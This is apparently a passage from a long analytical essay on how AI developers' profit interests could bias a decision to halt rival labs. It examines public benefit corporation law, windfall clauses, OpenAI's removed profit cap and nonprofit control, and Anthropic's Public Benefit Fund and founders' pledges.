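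The statute would equally allow directors to carry on. They could reason that AI will cure diseases, that rivals would build the model anyway and that shareholders deserve a return. A director with $20 billion of shares could cast the deciding vote, because those shares don't count as a conflict of interest. So PBC status lets directors stop, but it doesn't require them to or remove the profit that might lead them to carry on.

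The question may never reach the directors. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though a committee of the nonprofit can halt a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another officer make the final judgment on whether risk assessments and the plans based on them are adequate. But Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that the company's systems add relatively little to the risk from other developers' AI (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). A company in a race would find that argument the most tempting. Sharma also suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch, so that they can afford to stop.

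### Critics, defenders and investors

*AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (Marquis, 2025) calls public benefit corporation (PBC) status a successful form of "ethics-washing". Marquis argues that companies choose purposes vague enough to justify almost anything, and that shareholders are the wrong people to enforce them because most of the harm falls on others. He wants independent audits and measurable goals linked to managers' bonuses. He cites Musk's xAI, whose mission was to "understand the universe" and whose chatbot praised Hitler, as a badly behaved PBC. But CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its PBC status by May 2024, which was more than a year before Marquis wrote.

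Another of Marquis's complaints, that Delaware does not require measurable standards or public reports, is only partly fair. At least every two years, a PBC must tell its shareholders what objectives and standards its board has set and give them facts about its progress. But the board chooses the standards it is judged by, and nobody outside the company has to check the result.

In *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test* (Strine, 2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, writes that leaders who want to behave well lose their resolve when shareholders demand that they keep up with less scrupulous rivals. He wants binding regulation, and a duty on directors of every company to respect workers, customers and society. A rule that covered all AI developers would at least stop a reckless company from profiting from its rivals' restraint.

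Defenders reply that the PBC form was designed mainly to protect directors from shareholders and does this well. *Drakes Landing* supports them. Gadinis adds that a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so they could put the public first and withstand a fall in the share price. This answers the charge that PBC status is meaningless, but only if directors want to use their freedom. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell whom Ortutay interviewed, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

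Anthropic's prospectus gave investors some warning of that cost. Its founders' letter says the company held back its most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Anthropic also disclosed that safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company warned that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace its directors and managers. Anyone who read these disclosures before buying shares would struggle to claim that a costly delay surprised them.

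The prospectus also gives a reason Anthropic might not delay. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company told investors its success depends largely on having the best models, and that those models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company.

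Before the offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that PBC status might make some investors value the shares less. Any such effect was too small to prevent a record sale, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. Investors may have accepted that Anthropic would sometimes put its mission before their returns, or doubted that this would ever cost them much.

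## The windfall clause

Company law lets directors give up profit for humanity's sake, but it doesn't reduce what they stand to gain if they refuse. A windfall clause might reduce that gain. A company that signs one makes a binding promise, before it has made a fortune from AI, to give away a rising share of any extremely large profits.

The idea goes back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which proposed a "common good principle". According to *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading guide to the book, the principle allows people to develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely shared ideals. Bostrom wanted developers to accept it early, while nobody knew who would benefit most from it. He suggested that a company could honour it by keeping its profits up to a very high ceiling, say $1 trillion a year, and sharing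 the rest with all humanity. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* summarises a later fairness argument that people forced to take a risk deserve a share of the reward.

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned the suggestion into a detailed proposal. OpenAI was among their funders.

### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues measure a company's annual pre-tax profit against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They call a profit a windfall if it exceeds about 1% of that total. A company's payments would rise through brackets, as with income tax, though the brackets they give are only an illustration.

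Gross world product is now roughly $120 trillion. A company that earned $3 trillion, or 2.5% of it, would owe the following:

| Part of profit, as a share of gross world product | In today's dollars | Rate | Owed on $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | Next $10.8 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
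| Above 10% | The rest | 50% | $0 |

The total is about $371 billion, an average rate of 12.4%. If a fund divided it equally among everyone alive, each person would get about $45 a year.

The average rate shows how much the company gives away, but the marginal rate matters more for its incentives. At $3 trillion in profit the marginal rate is 20%, so the company's marginal stake, the part of each further dollar it keeps, is 80 cents. A company that could raise its profit from $1 trillion to $3 trillion by ending its rivals' work would still gain about $1.64 trillion a year after paying what it owed.

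In the earlier illustration, the clause would make almost no difference. That company's profit rose from $100 billion to $400 billion when its rivals stopped. It would owe nothing on the first figure and $2.8 billion on the second, so it would keep 99% of the gain. The founder with 2% of the shares would gain $59.4 billion instead of $60 billion.

One of O'Keefe and colleagues' design rules is that a signatory should always be better off earning more, because otherwise it might hide profits or stop innovating. That rule makes sense for their main purpose, which was to share wealth. Removing a profit interest would require a rate close to 100%, and even at 99% the founder would gain $600 million.

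Bostrom's ceiling comes closer to removing the profit interest. A company would keep none of its profit above $1 trillion a year, so it would have no financial reason to want more than that. But the company in the illustration would never reach the ceiling, so its founder would still gain the full $60 billion.

### Reasons to sign, and whether directors may

Signing is voluntary, so the proposal has to appeal to companies. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to win goodwill from customers and to recruit researchers more easily. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. Governments might also be less inclined to tax or seize a company that had promised to share its profits, particularly foreign governments whose citizens would receive some of the money. A signatory would get these benefits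 at once, even if the payments never came due.

The payments looked cheap in 2020, when O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. They put the expected cost of its promise, in present value, at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They discounted the future slightly too steeply by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. Dividing by 1.1, the usual way to apply a 10% rate, gives about $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

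Their legal argument depends on this low cost. Delaware courts expect a company's gifts to be reasonable, and use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. The company earning $3 trillion would exceed that limit. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it, and that the business judgment rule would then protect them. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. Those options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion, an absurd amount of pay for running such a small company, but nobody could have known in 2005 that they would be worth so much. A shareholder who objected to a clause would probably have only three years from the signing to sue.

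The leading developers can no longer assume that a windfall is so unlikely. Suppose one of them has a 10% chance of earning $3 trillion a year, starting in ten years and continuing forever. At a 10% discount rate, and with no growth in the world economy, the clause would cost it about $157 billion in today's money. That is more than a tenth of Anthropic's value at its public offering. As public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI have firmer legal grounds for such a promise than an ordinary company has, but their investors would have much more reason to resist it.

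O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less willing to sign the clause. They suggest treating a signature as evidence that a company doesn't expect a windfall soon. If they are right, the companies most likely to be able to halt their rivals are the least likely to sign.

### A model of racing under the clause

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether competing companies would join a windfall clause out of self-interest. They added the clause to a model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

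The players are *n* companies. Each has a capability, *c*, between 0 and some maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster leaves every company with 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much companies mind losing. If *e* is 0, losing is as good as winning, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

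When the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second company and *e* is enmity. If *Δ* is at least *e*, it chooses full safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

Under the clause, the winner gives away a share of its prize, *τ*. Companies may value donated money less than money they keep, so each donated dollar is worth only 1 − *d* to them. The payoffs if there is no disaster become:

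- for the winner, (1 − *τ*) + *τ*(1 − *d*)
- for each loser, (1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) + *τ*(1 − *d*)

The difference between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to (1 − *τ*)*e*, so the leader has less reason to cut corners. If the two companies in the example above pledged 80% of the prize and *d* were 0.3, the leader would choose full safety. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 0.76, and its rival's from 0.2 to 0.66. Both do better because the prize, though slightly smaller, is certain to survive. A 20% pledge, like the marginal rate at $3 trillion, would cut the chance of disaster only from 60% to 53%.

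Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being the only one bound. If companies pledge the whole prize before they know who is ahead, the race becomes completely safe and each gets 1 − *d*. They should sign whenever 1 − *d* is more than they would expect to get without a clause.

This is why a more dangerous race makes companies more willing to join. With two companies, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster without a clause is 23% and each company's expected payoff is 0.58, so they will join if *d* is below 0.42. With five companies, the chance rises to 45% and the expected payoff falls to 0.33, so they will join if *d* is below 0.67. Some would then sign even though they would rather a rival kept the money than have it go to the chosen causes. Bova and colleagues also find that companies would rarely want to leave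 once they learned who was ahead.

The result is encouraging about racing, but it depends on the winner keeping its promise to pay. During the race, the clause benefits the leader by making everyone safer. Once the leader has safely built its AI, it has already had that benefit and would be richer if it didn't pay. The result also requires every competitor to sign, which is demanding when some are in China. No player in the model can stop another's work, so the model doesn't show how a clause would affect a decision to halt rivals.

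### Hidden profits and weak courts

A signatory could try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary, distributing them to shareholders first, or selling its AI to a company that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of every subsidiary and point out that a company may not pay dividends out of money it owes. Selling the AI would not help much, because the clause would apply to the proceeds of the sale.

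A company could also legitimately postpone its profits for years by spending all its revenue on computing. Its shares might quadruple in the meantime, and the founder could sell some before the company owed anything. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on the company's stock market value instead. Managers can't easily lower that value without angering shareholders, but under this approach a company might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

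The alignment researcher Jan Leike doubted that any windfall clause could be drafted well enough to withstand a company's lawyers. In his 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagines a company that earns $11 trillion in a year and could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape its promise. If the drafters had a budget of $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one. Leike compares this with McDonald's libel case against two campaigners. The company reportedly spent several million dollars and the campaigners spent about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

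Leike's figures fit Bostrom's ceiling better than they fit the brackets, under which the company would owe about $2 trillion. One commenter replied that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping, since the outcome depends on the judge and the evidence. That seems right for an ordinary lawsuit, but it is less reassuring if the company can use the money to change the law or choose the judges.

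Even an honest court might not order the company to pay in full. John Bridge, then a law student, examined the clause under English law in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. English courts normally award damages for a broken contract. They order performance, which means making the party do what it promised, only if damages would be inadequate. Bridge feared that damages would fall far short of the promised sum and that courts would often refuse to order performance. A developer might then find it cheaper to break the promise. Bridge proposed that the contract name performance as the main remedy, and that companies promise a unique class of shares instead of cash, because nobody could buy those shares elsewhere. In *Towards a Worldwide, Wateright Windfall Clause*, Bridge reports shelving the project in 2023 with several questions still open.

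O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful agents in the world and might bribe or threaten officials. They suggest choosing countries with strong courts, making the company pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the fund access to any AI that would help the company in court. But a company willing to defy a court could also cut off the fund's access to that AI. A company that had halted all its rivals would be even harder to sue, because no other developer could supply the fund with comparable AI.

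### Who spends the money, and who keeps control

Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies. Profits otherwise belong to the shareholders, who include many ordinary savers, but under the clause a chief executive might influence where the donations went and so have more to gain from winning the race. The company earning $3 trillion would donate $371 billion under the clause. Without the clause, a founder with 2% of the shares would be entitled to about $7.4 billion of that money, whereas a founder who could direct the donations would control all of it.

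The obvious reply is that the company would not choose the recipients. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three independent bodies that could:

- a fund whose experts pay for the projects that do most for human welfare
- a Windfall Trust, with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary
- an "AI for Good" fund, whose teams would use AI to pursue goals such as ending hunger

Equal payments to everyone would leave a founder very little to decide. But O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting companies influence the spending as an incentive to sign, and they would give AI companies some seats on the third fund's board. They note that American courts seem to let managers direct company donations to their favourite charities. Larks's objection is therefore a good reason to exclude signatories from all spending decisions, though fewer companies might then sign.

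A well-run fund would still leave the company in charge of its AI. O'Keefe and colleagues concede this and say they have largely avoided the question of who should control advanced AI. They would make any shares paid into the fund nonvoting, so the company's leaders could give away half of a vast fortune and keep all the power they gained from a halt. They also discuss an alternative that would share control, in which a public fund buys stakes in AI companies and everyone gets a vote. They doubt it would work, since directors could block large purchases and some companies' founders hold most of the votes.

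### From the Windfall Trust to public wealth funds

No AI developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns and Anthropic's share fund are the nearest equivalents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, later backed a project called the Windfall Trust to design a worldwide safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI.

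In the United States, interest has moved to public wealth funds, which would invest money or shares from AI companies on citizens' behalf. Senator Kelly's office proposed an AI Horizon Fund, paid for by the industry, to help workers and build infrastructure. OpenAI then proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. AI companies would donate shares to the federal government, and some in the industry expect stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). In June, according to Prospect, President Trump promised to meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public".

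The Fulcrum describes a version from Altman in which the Treasury would sell off a 5% stake, worth $800 billion, over ten years. It criticises this version as a temporary bandage and calls for a larger, permanent fund like Norway's. For a 5% stake to be worth $800 billion, the companies would have to be worth $16 trillion altogether. At the latest valuations, 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic would come to less than $140 billion, so most of the money would have to come from other companies.

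Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the companies would pay in shares, Fortune (2026) reported. The text published by his office says that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but the fund would belong to Americans. A windfall clause could pay people in every country, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider one of its main advantages over national taxes.

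Public funds would reduce a founder's profit interest more than the brackets would, because the funds take a share of every dollar from the start. If each shareholder in the earlier illustration gave up 5% of their shares, the founder's gain from a halt would fall from $60 billion to $57 billion. Under Sanders's tax, it would fall to $30 billion. A court that disqualified a mayor over a $12 interest would still disqualify a founder who stood to gain either amount.

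A fund also gives the government a profit interest. If it owned half of that company, it would gain $1.5 trillion when the company's rivals stopped work, and a 5% stake would bring it $150 billion. The government is the most obvious body to decide on a halt in the company's place, but it would own part of the company that benefits. Ma (2026) argues in *AI needs its own sovereign fund* that good design can avoid conflicts between regulating companies and owning them. A company's motive for donating shares could also be a problem. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* quotes the *Financial Times* as reporting that the offer of shares was meant to "secure good relations with the administration".

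A fund that owned the same percentage of every developer would have a smaller conflict of interest, because it would lose money on the companies that had to stop. It could still make a profit overall if the remaining company raised its prices, and few governments are likely to own shares in another country's AI companies.

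## Capped returns, pledged shares and the promise to assist a rival

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give up some of what they might earn from AI. In 2018, OpenAI also promised to stop competing if a careful rival came close to building AGI, which is roughly the opposite of halting rivals.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the company expected to set lower caps for later investors. The nonprofit owned any profit above these caps. According to *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, an Obsolete newsletter article about the later removal of the caps, Brockman wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, it would create far more value than any existing company and return "all but a fraction" of it to the world.

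In 2023 *The Economist* reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten years, a cap of 100 times an investment would have risen to about 620 times.

Even a fixed cap does little to remove an investor's interest in a halt. Someone who invests $100 million with returns capped at 100 times that amount can receive up to $10 billion, so a halt to rivals' work could still quadruple their payout.

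| Payout if rivals continue | If rivals stop, without a cap | If rivals stop, with the cap | Gain with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | $6 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| $10 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |

An investor who expects $2 billion gains just as much from the halt as they would without a cap. Only an investor who is certain to receive the full $10 billion anyway has nothing to gain. An investor with a 25% chance of getting $10 billion and a 75% chance of getting nothing would gain $7.5 billion on average from a halt that made the payout certain.

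Returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled OpenAI and would have decided whether to halt anyone. The directors could not have kept the money for themselves, but the U.S. Supreme Court disqualified the mayor of Monroeville from judging cases even though the fines went to his town.

### Why OpenAI removed the cap

In May 2025, Altman announced in a letter to staff, published by OpenAI (2025), that the company would end the cap and move to ordinary shares. He wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. He expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to serve everyone who wanted its products.

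The change took effect that October, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to it with conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years, though OpenAI did not say how many.

Altman thought the cap on profits made sense if there was one dominant AGI effort. OpenAI would create that situation if it carried out a pivotal act that halted its rivals, but nothing in the new structure would bring the cap back, and investors could keep their share of the profits without limit.

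Critics doubted that the company needed the change. The economist Luigi Zingales argued that a limit of 100 times an investment hardly restricts fundraising. Obsolete pointed out that the caps mattered only if OpenAI did extremely well, so investors who wanted them gone must have thought this was a real possibility. Obsolete used assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek to consider a future in which OpenAI was worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before any extra shares or dilution.

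Not For Private Gain (2025) warned the attorneys general that giving up the caps could transfer extraordinary wealth from the public to OpenAI's investors. Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history.

OpenAI had some evidence for its position. It told California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned it down because of its nonprofit governance. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that investors in OpenAI's last two funding rounds could also reclaim $26.6 billion if it didn't shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. But OpenAI had agreed to those terms itself, and they show only that investors wanted a different structure, not that OpenAI couldn't have raised enough money under the old one.

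The new structure also gives the Foundation a large interest in a halt. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents it as an advantage that the Foundation's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds. That stake was 26% and worth $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Growth beyond ten times that value, or $5 trillion, could entitle the Foundation to extra shares, as well as making its existing ones more valuable. OpenAI's latest valuation is $1.25 trillion, so a halt that quadrupled it would bring the company exactly to that threshold.

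### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and gained the right to sell its technology, but only until OpenAI achieved AGI. If OpenAI had used an AGI to halt its rivals, Microsoft could not have sold that AGI, though it would still have had its capped share of OpenAI's profits.

The clause depended on deciding when AGI had arrived. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that leaves much open to dispute. According to a report in *The Information*, recounted by Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the two companies agreed on a financial test instead in 2023. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. Microsoft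 would therefore have kept its rights until OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit to pay it in full.

Both companies had a financial interest in whether AGI had arrived, because OpenAI could free itself from Microsoft by declaring it early and Microsoft could keep its rights by denying it. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration by OpenAI. This was a sensible way to handle a conflict of interest, and a developer that wanted to halt its rivals could have a similar panel check its claims about danger.

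The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The two companies could end the clause without anyone else's agreement, although anyone worried about who would profit from AGI had an interest in keeping it.

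### The promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

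A developer that keeps this promise stops competing rather than halting its rivals. If the company in the earlier illustration stopped its own work and kept only 5% of its value, the founder would lose $19 billion instead of gaining $60 billion.

The promise to assist a rival is therefore a good test of impartiality. Someone who thinks that, for everyone's safety, only one careful developer should finish the work ought to accept that this developer might be another company. A developer that would halt others but never step aside for them needs to explain why its own project is always the safest.

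But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, and it would have a strong financial reason to decide that the rival was neither. Competition law could also prevent OpenAI from keeping the promise, because it generally forbids rivals to agree that one of them will leave the market. And the promise would not remove or reduce the profit interest of the rival that carried on.

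OpenAI's promise to assist a rival once had some legal force. Not For Private Gain quoted the operating agreement of the for-profit arm, which put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The attorneys general could enforce this through their authority over the nonprofit. In May 2025, the campaign reviewed the restructuring plan and listed the fate of the promise as unknown.

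Altman left the promise out of the principles he published in April 2026. Desmarais noted that Altman instead described OpenAI as a much larger force in the world than before and pledged to be transparent about changes to its principles. Altman also expected that OpenAI might work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could still lead to a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stepping aside for anyone. OpenAI left the old Charter, which includes the promise, on its website, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would keep the promise.

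### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has never capped its investors' returns. In October 2026, a month before going public, it committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by 50%. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company wrote that technology companies often give executives share awards that grow with the company, and that it was directing such equity to the public instead. The comparison is fair, because such awards would have increased its leaders' personal stake in any decision to halt.

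The increases start from the offer price of $83, so the price has to reach $124.50 for the first, $186.75 for the second and about $280 for the third. It must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, so a brief jump doesn't count. If a halt quadrupled the price to $332, the board could make three additions, taking the fund from 5% of the company to about 11%, or nearer 10.5% after dilution from the new shares.

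Like the windfall clause's brackets, this takes a larger share from a more successful company, but it takes far too little to remove the profit interest. If the company in the earlier illustration had such a fund and its board made all three additions, a founder's stake would shrink from 2% to about 1.9%, and the founder would gain $55 billion from the halt instead of $60 billion.

Even that reduction depends on the fund giving its shares away. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes a statement in Anthropic's registration document that the fund's 846.8 million shares don't count as outstanding for accounting purposes while the fund holds them. Anthropic's other shareholders give up nothing until somebody else receives the shares or the money from selling them.

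Anthropic said it chose this form over a charity because it allows different kinds of giving. But it offers weaker protection, because state attorneys general can stop a charity from handing its assets back to its founders but can't stop an ordinary company's subsidiary from doing so.

The registration document leaves a good deal open:

- **The vote.** Anthropic announced the 5% "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later it told investors that it had contributed the shares, without mentioning a vote.
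- **Governance.** Anthropic's board decides who gets the money until it approves a governance structure for the fund. The company has promised to publish more details.
- **Recipients.** Anthropic has suggested large donations to nonprofits or payments to "specific populations", perhaps including workers who lose out because of AI. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but has not named any recipients or given a timetable.

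The fund's shares have no votes while Anthropic holds them, but they would generally gain votes if an outsider acquired them. Shareholders don't fully control the board that decides on the fund, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven members, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

### The founders' 80% pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the offer price, the donations would come to $112 billion, more than the fund is worth. Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, a figure that includes the founders' pledges, the fund and matched donations by staff. The founders' pledges make up about eight of those 20 percentage points.

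The company told investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering, so they will probably keep most of their profit interest through much of 2027.

Anthropic says the founders made the pledge when they started the company, before they had a fortune to protect. This is some evidence that they mean it. If the founder in the illustration kept the same promise, their personal gain from a halt would fall from $60 billion to $12 billion, and they would have another $48 billion to give away.

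This may not make the founder more impartial. If charities could save a life for every $5,000, the extra $48 billion would save 9.6 million people. A generous founder could therefore want the money more than a selfish one.

Sidgwick and Harsanyi would count those lives in favour of the halt. Saving those lives is equivalent to cutting the risk of human extinction by about 0.12 percentage points, so they should matter only in a close case. But the money would come partly from customers and rivals' shareholders, who might have used it well. A founder who hopes to save millions of people with the money also has another motive to believe that a rival is dangerous.

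Choosing the recipients is also a kind of power. A founder with $48 billion to donate could shape universities, medical research and public debate, and gain gratitude and fame for it. Trustees don't get this choice, so Boardman could not have satisfied the House of Lords by giving his profit to a hospital he chose. By that standard, someone who gives away the money but chooses who gets it has given up only part of the interest.

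The pledge also would not affect the founders' special voting share. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that this share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and that each founder keeps a say in how to use it by retaining 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the offering.

A founder could come closer to a trustee's standard by irrevocably transferring the shares, before any halt, to an independent body that chose the recipients. A private foundation run by the founder would not be enough, and neither would a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends grants to charities), because the founder would still influence where the money went.

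### Who can enforce or cancel the promises

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Who could change or cancel it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | The nonprofit, under the attorneys general's supervision | OpenAI, if Microsoft and the attorneys general didn't block it | Removed in October 2025 |
| Microsoft's AGI clause | OpenAI or Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft together | Ended in April 2026 |
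| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | The attorneys general until 2025; unclear since | OpenAI | In the Charter but not in the 2026 principles |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | No outside body that Anthropic has named | Anthropic's board | 5% contributed, no recipients named |
| The founders' 80% pledge | Nobody | Each founder | Revocable, with no timetable |

The cap was the hardest of these promises to cancel, because it was part of the investors' contracts and several outsiders could have blocked the change. OpenAI still removed it six years after creating it, when investors could imagine their returns reaching it. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that companies become less willing to promise away a windfall as it becomes more likely, and companies also seem to become less willing to keep such a promise.

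The nonprofit had the most to lose from removing the cap, since it was entitled to all returns above it. But the board that agreed to this on the nonprofit's behalf also oversaw the company whose investors wanted the cap removed.

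## Nonprofit control and benefit trusts

Caps and pledges are meant to reduce what a company's leaders would gain from a halt. Another remedy leaves that gain in place but has people with no claim on the profits decide whether to halt. In the earlier illustration, the founder's $60 billion would matter much less if somebody else had to approve the halt.

Oversight by people without shares works only if they can find out what the company knows and shareholders can't replace or ignore them. OpenAI gave this oversight role to the board of a nonprofit, and Anthropic gave it to a trust.

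### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its for-profit arm. The nonprofit's directors owed their duties to its mission and answered to no shareholders. OpenAI said in 2019 that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any time, and that those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

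On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, Helen Toner, gave examples in an interview the following May. She said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. OpenAI has said Altman had no personal financial interest in the fund. If Toner's account is right, the directors had full legal control of the company but lacked reliable information about what it was doing.

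Altman returned within five days. Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's whole staff, and most of them threatened to leave. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) reports that some outside investors considered valuing their stakes at zero. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for OpenAI and concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. So the crisis tested only whether the board could replace the chief executive, which should have been easier than stopping a dangerous model.

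Toner and Tasha McCauley, who agreed to step down from the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that companies' self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had an obvious reason to blame profit for their defeat. The board had also told staff very little about why it fired Altman, and might have kept more of their support by explaining itself better.

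### The 2025 settlement

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and fund work in health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun reviewing the plan that October, after news of it emerged. Under pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

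The two attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' profits.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
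- Only the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them.
- The company must use the principles in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which include the promise to assist a careful rival.

The Foundation also received its stake of about 26%, in the same deal that removed the cap on investors' returns.

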